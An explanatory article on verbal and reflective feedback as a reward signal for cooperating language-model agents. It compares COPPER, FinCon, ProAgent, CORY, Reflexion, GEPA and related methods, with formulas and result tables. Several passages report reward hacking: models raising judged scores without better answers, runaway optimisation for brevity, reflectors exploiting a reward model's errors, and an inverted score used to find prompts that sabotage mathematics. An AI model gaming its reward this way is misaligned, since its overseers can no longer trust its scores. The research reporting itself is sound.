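# Verbal and reflective feedback as a reward signal for cooperation between language-model agents

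## What counts as a reward, and what the four systems use

Verbal feedback is text that judges or explains an agent's behaviour and that the agent receives in order to change what it does next. In a system where several large language models (LLMs) work together, it may be a supervising model's criticism of a plan, or a note, called a reflection, that an agent writes about its own failed attempt and keeps for later ones. Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a family of training methods in which the signal is a number called the reward. Papers therefore speak of "verbal reinforcement", although the systems usually still use a number somewhere, and that number often determines what the system learns.

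Four systems from 2023 and 2024 show how wide the range is. COPPER trains a model to write reflections for a team of problem-solving agents. FinCon is a team of trading agents that revises its own instructions after gains and losses. ProAgent adjusts its plans to an unfamiliar partner, and CORY trains two copies of one model together on a shared score. COPPER ran on GPT-3.5 and CORY on GPT-2 and Llama-2. Newer models have replaced these, so the scores are out of date, but the differences between the designs still matter to anyone building or judging such a system.

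### Agents, prompts and weights

In reinforcement learning, an agent is whatever makes decisions and takes actions. A language model alone hardly qualifies. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, describes it as a stateless response generator that keeps no memory between calls and cannot act outside the conversation. An LLM agent adds memory and the ability to act. In the survey's formal account, the agent receives an observation, retrieves relevant material from memory, reasons about it, forms a plan, picks an action, carries it out with a tool and stores the result. A trading agent completes this loop once when it reads the morning's news, retrieves a record of yesterday's loss, sells a stock and records the sale.

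The rule that links what an agent observes to what it does is its policy. Sun, Huang and Pompili (2024), in *LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a function that gives each possible action a probability, given the observation. For a language model the actions are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Ma, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Coevolving with the Other You*, the paper that introduced CORY, obtain the probability of a whole answer *a* to a query *s* by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens *w*, each one conditional on the text before it:

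π(a | s) = π(w₁ | s) × π(w₂ | s, w₁) × … × π(wₙ | s, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Llama-2 chooses among 32,000 tokens at every step, so even a short answer is one of an enormous number of possibilities.

The prompt and the model's weights determine these probabilities. The prompt is the model's input text: its role, its instructions, any stored memories and the task at hand. The weights are the numbers in the network that are set by training, and the GPT-2 Large model that Ma and colleagues used has 774 million of them. Changing either the prompt or the weights changes the policy. If an agent keeps making arithmetic mistakes, for example, its developers can add a line to the prompt telling it to recompute every total, or they can train it on many problems until it is likely to recompute without that line.

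Qi and colleagues note that prompt changes are easy to inspect and do not erase what the model already knows, but are limited by the model's existing abilities and maximum input length. Changing the weights takes a lot of computation at first but adds none when the model is used afterwards. It might also weaken the model's general abilities. For this reason, Bo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reflective Multi-Agent Collaboration based on Large Language Models* (the COPPER paper), left the models that act in the task unchanged rather than fine-tuning them (training them further) on collaboration data.

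The mathematical notation hides this difference. Ma and colleagues use θ for a model's weights, as is usual. *FinCon* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses θ for a set of written prompts, and "optimising the policy" there means rewriting those prompts. The two papers can therefore state nearly the same objective, to find the θ that earns the most, while describing different operations.

### Rewards and reinforcement learning

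A reward is a number that scores an outcome and that a learning procedure tries to increase. In FinCon it is the day's profit or loss. Bo and colleagues scored answers to one set of questions by their overlap with a reference answer, and gave credit for mathematics and chess only when the answer matched exactly. These are all outcome checks, meaning information from outside the model on whether an attempt succeeded. In one of CORY's experiments, the task was to complete film reviews in a positive tone, and the reward came from a second model that rated the sentiment of the text. Ma and colleagues call this kind of reward subjective, because it imitates human judgement, and call a fixed rule, such as one for grading a sum, objective. A high subjective reward is weaker evidence of success than a high objective one, because the rating model can be wrong.

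Reinforcement learning scores the results of an agent's actions and adjusts its policy to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A language model's output is normally scored only after the last token, so a single score covers an answer of several hundred tokens without indicating which part made it good or bad. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the training algorithm in both COPPER and CORY, raises the probability of outputs that scored better than expected and keeps each adjustment small so that one batch of scores cannot change the policy too much.

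Both papers also charge the model for drifting away from its starting point. In simplified form, the quantity that CORY's training tries to increase for each model is

task reward − η × KL(current policy, original policy)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved and η sets the price of moving. The penalty applies at every token and the task reward only at the end. Ma and colleagues include it because a model that chases a sparse reward without restraint tends towards what they call distribution collapse: over-optimised, highly biased output.

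A sentence such as "you ignored the second document" can't go directly into that formula. A system can convert it into a number or put it in the prompt, where it changes the next answer without any training. Much of the interest in verbal feedback comes from this second option. Bo and colleagues compare a reflection to a gradient, the quantity that tells a training algorithm which way to adjust the weights, because a reflection gives a concrete direction for improvement, which a bare score does not. The comparison gives reflections too much credit, because a gradient is calculated from the reward, while a reflection is a model's guess about what went wrong and can be false even when it is fluent.

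### Shared interests and social dilemmas

Feedback of any kind serves a different purpose when agents want the same thing than when they do not. Two people carrying a sofa down a staircase face a common-interest task, because both receive the same payoff if the sofa arrives in one piece. If they fail, it is because they coordinated badly. Two flatmates with a dirty kitchen face a social dilemma, in which each gains by defecting although both do better if both cooperate. Suppose each flatmate who cleans uses 3 units of effort and gives both flatmates 2 units of benefit. If both clean, each ends up 1 ahead. If neither does, each gets 0. If only one cleans, that person loses 1 and the other gains 2. Each is therefore better off by 1 for not cleaning, whatever the other does.

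Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, divide systems of agents into cooperative, competitive and mixed-motive ones, and hold that most realistic settings mix the motives. They write the payoff of agent *i* in a mixed-motive system as

uᵢ = αᵢ × (own payoff) + (1 − αᵢ) × (collective payoff)

with αᵢ between 0 and 1. At α = 1 the agent cares only about itself, and when α = 0 for every agent they all have the same payoff, which makes the task one of common interest. In the kitchen, let the collective payoff be the sum for both flatmates. Cleaning lowers the cleaner's own payoff by 1 and raises the sum by 1, so it becomes worthwhile as soon as α falls below one half.

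Changing the payoffs removes the dilemma here, without persuasion or reprimand. CORY does the same from the start by giving each of its two models the sum of both their scores. Success under this arrangement shows that the models can make use of each other, but not whether either would give up a private gain for the other's sake.

Even when agents share a payoff, it is hard to work out how much each one contributed to the result, a problem called credit assignment. Bo and colleagues warn that if every agent's reflection earns the same team score, training can produce "lazy reflectors", because a useless reflection is rewarded for other agents' work. Better information about who contributed what would be enough to correct a lazy reflector, because, despite the resemblance to free riding, it has nothing to gain from the team's failure.

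### Four questions to ask of a feedback signal

The word "feedback" covers so many arrangements that it helps to put the same questions to each.

1. Who writes it? The author may be the acting agent, a separate model, another agent, a person, or a fixed program that issues only a score.
2. On what evidence? A correct answer or a profit figure comes from outside the model. A model that merely rereads its own work has nothing to go on except the judgement that produced the work.
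3. What does it change? It may alter the current plan, the prompt for the next attempt, the weights, or the payoffs themselves.
4. Does a number still decide what counts as better? If so, the system will tend towards whatever that number measures, however wise the accompanying prose.

The usual lists of feedback sources mix who writes the feedback with what evidence informs it, so the two need separate questions. The survey *Large Language Model Agent* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists environmental input, human guidance, model introspection and multi-agent collaboration. A COPPER reflection fits two of these categories, because a model writes it and a score from the environment informs it. A single label would hide this combination, which is far more trustworthy than introspection alone.

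| System | Who writes it? | On what evidence? | What does it change? | Does a number decide what counts as better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPPER | A reflector model that all the agents share | The record of the attempt, the agents' roles and the task score | The actors' prompts for the next attempt; in training, also the reflector's weights | Yes: the task score, and a reward for each reflection that derives from it |
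| FinCon | A risk-control component, together with the manager agent's review of its own decisions | Past reasoning, profit and loss, and a measure of market risk | Prompts, including the manager's written investment beliefs | Yes: profit and loss, subject to risk |
| ProAgent | The acting agent | The teammate's behaviour, from which the agent infers intentions | The current plan and the agent's beliefs about the teammate | No: it has no reward of its own |
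| CORY | Nobody writes a judgement; a scoring function issues a number | The answers of both models | The weights of both models | Yes, entirely |

"Verbal reward" is a poor name for what COPPER uses, because its verbal feedback and its reward go to different models. The actors, the models that attempt the task, receive text. The reflector receives a numerical counterfactual reward, which is the team's score with one agent's reflection minus the team's score without it. PPO then trains the reflector to write reflections that earn a higher reward. The reflector also takes the task score as an input whenever it writes, both in training and in use, so the design lacks a required input when nobody can score an attempt.

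Yu and colleagues call FinCon's method "conceptual verbal reinforcement", which is a fair description of how the system revises itself, since written lessons carry over from one round of trading to the next and no weights change. But they define the reward function as daily profit and loss, so lessons are judged by financial results. The system's goal is to maximize the discounted total of that reward while controlling risk.

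ProAgent does not use a reward. According to Luo and colleagues, its agents infer what their teammates intend and update their beliefs accordingly, so "verbal feedback" is a better term than "reward." The lack of a reward is also a weakness, because the method has no score to confirm that a revised belief is more accurate than the one it replaced.

CORY is at the other extreme. All the lasting change in its models comes from the numeric reward. One model, the pioneer, answers a query, and the other, the observer, receives the query and that answer before writing its own. The pioneer's answer influences what the observer writes, but it is not verbal feedback because it doesn't judge or explain anything the observer did. Ma and colleagues report that even a partly correct answer can help the observer.

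### How surveys group the systems

Surveys sort these systems by several principles, which can put dissimilar systems in the same category. Luo and colleagues place ProAgent and CORY under cooperative co-evolution, along with CAMEL, a framework in which agents play assigned roles, because agents in all three improve by working with other agents. Grouping ProAgent with CORY doesn't help someone choose a method, since ProAgent revises beliefs during a task while CORY retrains weights before it.

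Qi and colleagues classify methods by what they change, which is closer to a builder's concerns. COPPER keeps its actors' weights frozen but trains its reflector. The survey's text describes it as an example of changing prompts while the weights stay frozen. The comparison table is more exact and lists COPPER under both prompts and parameters, with reflection plus reinforcement learning as the mechanism and the environment plus the model itself as the source of feedback. The survey's tables of self-improving systems do not include the other three, but by the same principle FinCon would go under prompts and CORY under parameters.

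Two surveys describe FinCon differently. *Integrating Large Language Models in Financial Investments and Market Analysis* (2025) matches the original paper in describing a manager agent that refines its investment beliefs from past trends in profit and loss. *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (2025) credits FinCon with "domain-adaptive fine-tuning" as well as verbal reinforcement. Fine-tuning ordinarily means changing a model's weights, but Yu and colleagues define FinCon's policies by their prompts and improve them by rewriting those prompts. A reader who relied on the second survey would therefore budget for training that FinCon does not need.

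An older division, from Sun and colleagues, separates closed-loop methods, which use feedback or reward from the environment, from open-loop methods, which do not. They class Reflexion, the 2023 method on which COPPER builds, as open-loop and write that it does not consider reward. This classification is hard to defend. Bo and colleagues, who adapted Reflexion as a baseline for their experiments, describe it as generating reflections from earlier attempts and environmental rewards, and Sun and colleagues themselves summarize it as turning feedback from the task environment into text. The mistake is easy to make because the score is no longer visible once it has been turned into written advice.

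Hao and colleagues list COPPER among cooperative systems, and *Reasoning based on symbolic and parametric knowledge bases* (2025) classifies it as multi-agent collaboration. All four systems fit that description, because their developers tested each one on tasks with a shared objective. COPPER's agents worked jointly on factual questions, school mathematics and chess puzzles. FinCon's analysts and manager served a single trading account and were not rivals of one another, although other traders in a market are rivals. ProAgent's tasks were cooperative, and CORY's two models each received the whole of their combined score. No agent in these tests could gain by letting a teammate down, so the results concern coordination and do not show how an agent would respond to written criticism when it could gain by defecting.

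## Turning a failed attempt into a written lesson

COPPER grew out of *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), which applies reflection to a single agent. *Reflexion* leaves the agent's weights fixed and gives it a short memory of written lessons, which it reads before trying the same task again. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) applies this design, with few changes, to agents that control household devices.

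### The Reflexion loop

Besides the actor and the reflector, the loop has an evaluator that scores each attempt. One language model can fill all three roles under different prompts, and a fixed program can replace the evaluator.

1. **Attempt.** The actor works on the task and leaves a record of what it saw, thought and did.
2. **Outcome check.** The evaluator turns that record into a score, often only pass or fail.
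3. **Reflection.** The reflector reads the record, the score and the lessons already in memory, then writes down what went wrong and what to do instead.
4. **Storage.** The system adds this text to the actor's memory and drops older lessons once the memory is full.
5. **New attempt.** The actor starts the task again with the lessons in its prompt. The loop ends when an attempt passes or the permitted tries run out.

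In one of Shinn and colleagues' examples, from a text-based game of household tasks called ALFWorld, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picked up the mug from desk 1, where the lamp also stood, then walked to desk 2 and tried to switch on a lamp that wasn't there. In its reflection, the agent blamed the order of its search, mug before lamp, and noted that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second attempt, it went to desk 1, again picked up the mug first, and then turned on the lamp. Its diagnosis was therefore probably wrong, but its note about the lamp's location was what it needed.

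The outcome check varied with the task. The household game signals only that a task is complete, so the researchers counted an attempt as failed if the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. For HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, a program compared the agent's answer with the correct one. For programming, the model wrote up to six unit tests (short checks of what the code returns for a given input) and ran its code against them.

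With GPT-3 as the actor, the agent completed 130 of 134 household tasks over 12 trials. On HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, GPT-4 rose from 80% to 91%. These scores are now dated, and a comparison on 100 HotPotQA questions is better evidence about the method. Shinn and colleagues gave one agent the record of its last attempt and gave another both the record and a written reflection. The reflection added 8 percentage points to the gain from the record alone.

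The loop also failed on WebShop, a simulated online shop. The researchers stopped after four trials because the agent was not improving and its reflections were unhelpful. They concluded that the method struggles when a task calls for varied exploration. StarChat-beta, a much weaker model than GPT-4, scored 26% on HumanEval with or without reflection.

### A worked example with two agents

Suppose two agents have to order coaches for a school trip. The counter reads the attendance file and reports a total, and the booker works out how many 50-seat coaches to order. The file lists 94 pupils on one sheet and 8 members of staff on another. The counter reads only the first sheet and reports 94, so the booker orders 2 coaches. The 102 people travelling need 3, so the outcome check returns "fail".

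| Agent | Useless reflection | Useful reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Counter | "I should be more careful and communicate better with my partner." | "I totalled only the pupils' sheet. The file also has a staff sheet. Next time, add up every sheet and say which ones the total covers." |
| Booker | "I got the number of coaches wrong and will double-check it." | "I divided a total without knowing whom it covered. Next time, ask whether it includes staff before dividing." |

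A reflection is useful when it points to something in the record of the attempt and names an action the agent can take. If it would fit almost any failure, an agent that follows it won't know what to do differently.

A reflection can also be specific and wrong. The booker might write, "Always order one coach more than the division suggests." On the next attempt it orders 3 coaches and passes the check, even though the counter still hasn't found the staff sheet. The false lesson stays in memory, so for a later trip of 80 people the booker orders 3 coaches when 2 would be enough. A passing score therefore supports the answer directly but the lesson only indirectly. Testing the lesson on several different trips would expose the mistake.

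Either of the two useful reflections would have been enough, because the counter could have found the second sheet unprompted or the booker could have asked about it. Working out which reflection mattered is another problem, called credit assignment, which COPPER's counterfactual reward addresses.

### Choices in building the loop

A self-written reflection needs only another call to the same model, which already has the record. But the model is likely to miss the same things again. Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Reflex*, point out that when the model that failed also writes the critique, it rarely contradicts a tool result that is wrong but looks well formed. If the counter's file reader silently skips the staff sheet, the counter has nothing to indicate that the sheet is missing. A separate critic may have other evidence or better training, but it is a second model to train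 and run. Yuan and Xie (2025), in *Reinforce LLM Reasoning through Multi-Agent Reflection*, trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions. Its reasoning improved, but it struggled on the harder test sets, where a separate actor and critic did better.

The designer must next decide how much of the team's record the reflector should see. A reflector that saw only the booker's record would find a plausible total and a correct division, and would probably blame the wrong step. The full record contains the cause, but also everything else the agents said and did. For a long task, it makes sense to have one model read the full record and pass each agent the part that concerns it.

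Shinn and colleagues kept three lessons for household tasks and questions and one for programming, mainly because the models of the time could take only a limited amount of text. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* also sets the limit at three and discards the oldest lesson first, which can delete a good lesson to make room for a bad one. With a larger memory, though, the actor has to work out which lessons apply. Yuan and Xie's agents normally saw only the latest answer and criticism, and did worse when given the full history. The researchers had trained them on the short version, so unfamiliar input may explain part of the drop.

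When to stop retrying depends on how much the builder trusts the outcome check. If the check is reliable, the loop can end as soon as an attempt passes. On HotPotQA, Shinn and colleagues also gave up on a question after three consecutive failures, which limits the number of attempts at a question the agent can't solve. If no check is available when the system is used, the last answer isn't necessarily the best, so Yuan and Xie take a majority vote over all the answers produced along the way.

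### The case for words and the case against

A score discards most of what the evaluator knew. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, give the example of two comments. One calls an answer redundant but correct, and the other calls a different answer compact but full of typos. Both comments might become a reward of 0.8, although they call for different corrections. Scores are also hard to compare across tasks, since a high score is much easier to earn on simple sums than on a difficult game. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a similar loss of information in programming. A compiler, which translates source code into a form a computer can run, may report the line and nature of an error, but the grading system reduces that report to a zero.

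The main objection is that text has no built-in order. A score of 7 is higher than a score of 6, but it is unclear whether "correct but verbose" is better than "concise with a small gap in the argument". Somebody has to rank them, and a rule for doing so consistently is close to a score. Text can also be false, as the booker's spare coach shows, and the reflector in Reflexion usually starts from a numeric verdict. A fair test would check whether verbal feedback adds anything to the number, and whether it works without one.

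### Rewriting prompts compared with reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues tested the first of these. Their method, GEPA, improves the prompts of a system that may contain several model calls, without changing the model weights. In each round, it runs one version of the system on a few training tasks. A reflecting model then receives one component's current prompt, the record of the run, the score and any text from the grader, and writes a new prompt. If the new version scores higher on the same tasks, GEPA adds it to a pool and tests it on a validation set, a separate group of tasks for choosing between versions. At the end, it returns the version with the best average validation score.

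The comparison method was GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several answers to a question and trains the weights to favour those that score above the group's average. Both methods started from Qwen3 8B, a small open model. GRPO had 24,000 rollouts (complete, scored attempts) per task.

| Task | Before | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: questions over several documents | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 | 6,871 |
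| IFBench: following instructions | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 | 3,593 |
| HoVer: finding evidence for claims | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 | 7,051 |
| PUPA: delegating work without leaking private data | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025: competition mathematics | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math: mixed mathematics | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.23 | 48.91 | 54.85 | 3,936 |

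GEPA gained most where the system lacked something that an instruction could supply. Its HotpotQA prompt, for example, includes an instruction to search for what the first search missed rather than rephrase the original question. GRPO did better on AIME, perhaps because a written rule helps less when the reasoning itself is difficult, but the gap was about two problems in a set of only 30. Agrawal and colleagues note that recent GRPO projects use up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts. The results are therefore better evidence that reflection learns quickly than that it eventually performs better.

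Written lessons are also easier to transfer between models than changes to a model's weights. Prompts that GEPA developed with Qwen3 8B raised the average score of GPT-4.1 Mini, a stronger model from another company, by 9 points without further changes.

Much of GEPA's improvement still depended on numerical scores. In a separate comparison on four of the tasks, the researchers kept the reflection procedure and changed only how scores were used to select the next version to revise. Always revising the version with the best average score raised the result by 6.05 points, while GEPA's own rule, which keeps any version that comes top on at least one validation task, raised it by 12.44. The main experiment also used most of its rollouts for validation, which produces scores but no text.

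Another experiment shows that the score determines whether GEPA writes helpful or harmful instructions. Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score, so that GEPA searched for prompts that stated the task correctly but made GPT-5 Mini fail at competition mathematics. It found a prompt padded with trivia about honey and dolphins, which lowered accuracy from 76% to 10%.

### Training on the feedback itself

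Luo, Liu and colleagues took up the harder question of whether words can do without a number. Their model reads a piece of feedback together with a question and learns to produce the answer that earned that feedback, whether good or bad. In use, the system places praise before a new question, and the model produces the kind of answer that would deserve it. They call this a feedback-conditional policy. For a question *x*, an answer *o* and feedback *c*, the ideal version satisfies

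π(o | x, c) ∝ π_ref(o | x) × p(c | x, o)

where π_ref is the original model and the last term is the probability that answer *o* would receive feedback *c*. Suppose the original model gives answer A with probability 0.2 and answer B with probability 0.8, and a reviewer would praise A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time. The products are 0.18 and 0.08. Dividing each by their sum gives A a probability of about 0.69, so asking for praise has made the better answer the likelier one.

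The researchers show that, when *c* is praise, this policy also maximises the log-probability of praise, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. This objective has the same form as CORY's, with the log-probability of praise in place of the task reward. In theory, then, the policy still maximises a numerical reward, although the method never has to calculate it.

In the experiments, GPT-5-nano scored answers from Qwen2.5-7B and wrote feedback on them. The researchers used the scores to train a GRPO version for comparison. The original model averaged 27.0% over five mathematics tests. Training on a fixed collection of answers and feedback raised this to 28.8%, compared with 30.4% for a method that trained only on correct answers. After a further stage, in which the model produced new answers and received new feedback, it averaged 38.7%, against 38.4% for GRPO. This 0.3-point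 difference is too small to favour either method, since changing a batch setting moved the text-trained model's average by 3.4 points.

Matching GRPO is still a notable result for a method that doesn't train directly on scores. The paper's claim that the method works without verifiers or data filtering is harder to accept. Before the first stage, the researchers discarded questions that the model always got right or always got wrong, then picked one correct and one incorrect answer to each remaining question. They also used GPT-5-nano's scores to decide which comments counted as praise, so the method still relied on scores to select its training data.

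The experiments also bear on reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its score without doing the task better. Later in training, GPT-5-nano gave the GRPO-trained model's answers higher scores than the text-trained model's, although they were no more accurate. Verbal feedback can also be over-optimised. When the praise included comments such as "concise", answers became shorter, received more praise for brevity and became shorter still, until training became unstable. The researchers had to remove comments about length.

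### Reflection without an outcome check

The loop is weakest when a model rereads its answer, decides what is wrong and tries again with no outside information. Yuan and Xie cite 2024 papers by Huang and colleagues and by Kamoi and colleagues for the finding that language models cannot reliably correct their errors this way. Shinn and colleagues had already found the same weakness in their own system when they removed parts of the loop one at a time and tested it on the 50 hardest HumanEval problems, translated into Rust.

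| Version | Runs its own tests? | Writes reflections? | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | No | No | 60% |
| Reflection without tests | No | Yes | 52% |
| Tests without reflection | Yes | No | 60% |
| Full Reflexion | Yes | Yes | 68% |

Reflection without tests made the programs worse. The agent could not tell when a program was already correct, so it kept editing, and some of its edits did harm. With tests alone, the agent found errors but did not repair them any better. Results improved only when it used both. Each 8-point difference is just four problems, so the exact sizes mean little, but the pattern fits how the method works.

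Some arithmetic shows why blind revision is risky. Let *p* be the share of first answers that are correct, *f* the share of wrong answers that a revision fixes and *b* the share of correct answers that it breaks. Revision helps only if

(1 − p) × f > p × b

If 60 of 100 answers are correct, and revision fixes 10% of the wrong ones and breaks 15% of the correct ones, the model gains 4 correct answers and loses 9. At 90% accuracy, revision helps only if the rate of fixing wrong answers is more than nine times the rate of breaking correct ones. A stronger model may well be a better critic, but it also has more correct answers to break. An outcome check removes most of this risk because the agent can then leave the correct answers alone.

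Reflexion can fail to help when the agent's own tests are unreliable. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, it scored 77.1%, while GPT-4 alone scored 80.1%. About 16% of the programs that passed the agent's tests were wrong, compared with about 1% on HumanEval. The agent submitted the wrong ones without revising them because it stopped once its tests passed.

Self-criticism can still hurt a newer model's results on the hardest tasks, even when it helps overall. Dong and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, a small model released in 2025, with a version of Reflexion that they describe as relying on self-generated critiques. Across five sets of tasks that require many calls to outside tools, Reflexion raised the average score from 40.2 to 44.7. But on VitaBench, which had the lowest scores of the five, it lowered the score from 11.4 to 6.8. The researchers did not try Reflexion on the much larger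 models in their comparison, so these results offer little evidence about those.

Information from outside the model can also mislead it. When Dong and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on a benchmark that adds faults to tool results, its score on one set of tasks fell from 81 to 61. An agent that treats every tool result as a reliable check on whether it succeeded will write confident lessons from faulty ones.

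### Learning to criticise and recover

Developers can check answers during training even if nobody can check them when the system is in use. Yuan and Xie do this with DPSDP (direct policy search by dynamic programming), which trains a critic along with the actor. The actor answers a mathematics question, the critic comments, and the actor revises. Each answer earns a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. There is no correct comment to compare the critic's comment with, so its value is the chance that the actor's next answer will be right. Yuan and Xie sample several comments on the same answer, estimate this chance for each by letting the actor respond, and train the critic to prefer the comments that led to correct revisions.

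Comments can therefore be ranked by how likely they are to lead to a correct answer, regardless of how persuasive they sound. In use, the critic doesn't have the correct answer, so it relies on what it learned about which comments help.

On MATH 500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, five rounds of answers and a majority vote raised accuracy above that of the first answer alone, from 58.2% to 63.2% for models based on Ministral, from 55.8% to 58.4% for Llama-3.1 and from 60.4% to 62.0% for Qwen2.5. Some of the gain may come from the vote rather than the critic, because a vote over several answers often beats a single answer even without criticism. Yuan and Xie also observe that only a small fraction of first answers changed between right and wrong in later rounds.

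Dong and colleagues apply the same idea to a single agent that uses tools. They built 557 simulated services, each with a database and programs that check whether a task has succeeded. They then inserted faults modelled on 24,510 real error messages. Nine models attempted the tasks, and another model compared successful and failed attempts at the same task and wrote 1,170 recovery rules, about two per service.

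Their training method, Agent-Reflex, teaches the model to apply these rules and recover from mistakes without being reminded. It returns a failed attempt to the moment just before the first mistake, shows the model the relevant rule and lets it continue. If the checking program confirms success, the continuation becomes a training example, with the rule deleted from the prompt. Other examples restart the task from the beginning or include a correction from a simulated user.

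In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the model first acts without the rule in its prompt. The system then calculates how likely each token of that action would have been with the rule in the prompt, and training favours the tokens that the rule makes more likely. This combines verbal and numeric feedback more closely than the other methods do, because the written rule produces a numeric signal for every token, alongside the usual score for the whole attempt.

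The trained model averaged 58.6 on the five sets of tool-use tasks, compared with 44.7 for Reflexion and 40.2 for the original Qwen3-8B. Much of that gain probably comes from practice in realistic environments. Dong and colleagues followed an earlier method, Agent-World, in building their environments, and their own reproduction of it reached 53.6, so a fairer estimate of the gain from the new elements is 5 points. Reflection appears to help, since leaving out the examples of recovery from a mistake lowered the score on one set of tasks with added faults from 45.9 to 41.3.

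### Criticising the organisation of a team

DPSDP's critic and actor divide the work on one answer, and Agent-Reflex trains one agent. *Embodied LLM Agents Learn to Cooperate in Organized Teams* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2024) had earlier used written feedback on a whole team. Its embodied agents, meaning agents that act in a physical or simulated space, did housework in a virtual home. Each could see only the room it was in and could message the others. Without instructions on how to organise themselves, groups of three repeated messages and interrupted one another's work.

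The Criticize-Reflect method rewrites the team's organisation. After each task, a critic model reads everything the agents said and did, picks out the steps that seemed to matter, comments on each agent and ranks them as leaders. A coordinator model receives these comments, along with the time taken and the amount of communication, and writes a new description of how the team should work. This description is included in every agent's prompt for the next task. The teams started with one leader, and the new arrangements included a chain of command, a pair of leaders and a leadership that changed during the task.

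The gains in speed are uncertain. Over 20 random starting positions, teams of three GPT-3.5 agents finished faster under the new organisation, which the researchers report as statistically significant (t(38) = 1.73, p < .05). The p-value was 0.06 for GPT-4 teams and 0.38 for mixed teams. These values match one-sided tests, which check only for improvement. A two-sided test would put even the GPT-3.5 result at about 0.09. The GPT-4 and mixed teams communicated less under the new organisation, while the GPT-3.5 teams communicated slightly more.

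The critic appears to have been necessary. When Guo and colleagues removed it, the coordinator had to work from the full log, performance fell, and the new instructions became vague. For example, the coordinator proposed a "flexible communication network with rotating leadership roles", which gives an agent carrying a plate little guidance. The prompt for the best organisation, developed for preparing afternoon tea, also beat a fixed GPT-4 leader over six new tasks, mostly because of the three harder ones.

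The researchers also tried criticism during the task, by telling agents they could correct the leader if its instructions were wrong. GPT-4 teams became somewhat faster and GPT-3.5 teams somewhat slower, though neither difference was statistically significant, and both kinds of team communicated more. Being allowed to correct the leader does little to help an agent that can't tell when the leader is wrong. It is also uncertain whether the critic could judge individual agents well enough to rank them. It relied on its own reading of the log, because the time and communication figures covered only the whole team.

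## Crediting each agent's reflection: COPPER

When a team fails at a task and then succeeds, each agent has usually received a new reflection in between. Suppose the counter and the booker from the school trip both write one, and their next order is correct, so the team's score rises from 0 to 1. The rise would be the same whether the counter's reflection was enough by itself, the booker's was, or the pair needed both. Rewarding both reflections would encourage the lazy reflectors that Bo and colleagues warn about, so COPPER repeats the attempt without one of the reflections and checks whether the score falls.

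### Scoring a single agent's reflections

COPPER extends *Retroformer* (Yao, Heinecke and colleagues, 2023), a method for single agents. *Retroformer* trains the model that writes reflections, because an untrained one often restates a failure without explaining it. In one example, the correct answer was "Teen Titans Go", but the agent submitted "Teen Titans" as well. The reflection presented the same failed steps as a new plan, and the agent repeated its mistake.

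Retroformer leaves the actor frozen and trains a smaller model as the reflector. It rates each reflection by the change in score between two attempts:

rating = score of the next attempt − score of the attempt just made

If an agent scores 0.2, reads a reflection and then scores 0.7, the reflection is rated 0.5. The reflector is trained on these ratings with PPO. Only the reflector needs training, so the actor can be a commercial model whose weights are inaccessible. Yao and colleagues report that success rates improved by 18% on HotPotQA with four retries, by 36% on the household game ALFWorld with three, and by only 4% on WebShop, a simulated shop where Reflexion had also made little progress.

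The rating assumes that the actor would have repeated its old result without the reflection. Yao and colleagues argue that most of any change should come from the reflection, because the actor is frozen and runs at a low temperature, which makes its output less random. This is reasonable for one agent, but in a team the change comes from all the new reflections together, and the rating can't separate their effects.

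A second weakness is that harmful and useless reflections both get a rating of 0 on pass-or-fail tasks. The system reflects only after a failure, so the earlier score is always 0 and the rating can never be negative.

### How COPPER trains its reflector

Bo and colleagues proceed as follows.

1. The team attempts a task. The agents speak in a fixed order and post their messages to a shared pool. Because the full conversation might exceed a model's input limit, another model keeps a running summary of it from each agent's point of view.
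2. One shared reflector writes a separate reflection for each agent. It reads a description of that agent's role, all the agents' summaries and the team's score.
3. The team tries again with all the new reflections in its prompts.
4. The system repeats this second attempt once for each agent, leaving out that agent's new reflection and keeping the others. The difference in score is the reflection's counterfactual reward.
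5. The researchers fine-tune the reflector on the reflections with positive rewards, so that it learns to write similar ones.
6. They collect a second set of rewards with the fine-tuned reflector and train a reward model, in this case GPT-2, to predict a reflection's reward from its text and the prompt that produced it.
7. PPO trains the reflector to write reflections that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting from the version produced in step 5.

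The actors stay frozen. All agents share one reflector, so their training data can be pooled and only one model needs tuning. The role descriptions let the reflector give a teacher and a student different advice.

The reward model saves a great deal of computation because PPO can try new reflections without rerunning the team for each one. But PPO then optimises a predicted reward, so the reflector can learn to exploit the reward model's errors. After training, the system no longer needs the reruns or the reward model.

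### What the counterfactual reward measures

Bo and colleagues define the reward in two stages. Let *r* be the score of the old attempt, *r′* the score of a new attempt made with every agent's reflection, and *r′₋ᵢ* the score of a new attempt made without agent *i*'s reflection.

overall reward = *r′* − *r*

marginal reward = *r′₋ᵢ* − *r*

counterfactual reward = (*r′* − *r*) − (*r′₋ᵢ* − *r*) = *r′* − *r′₋ᵢ*

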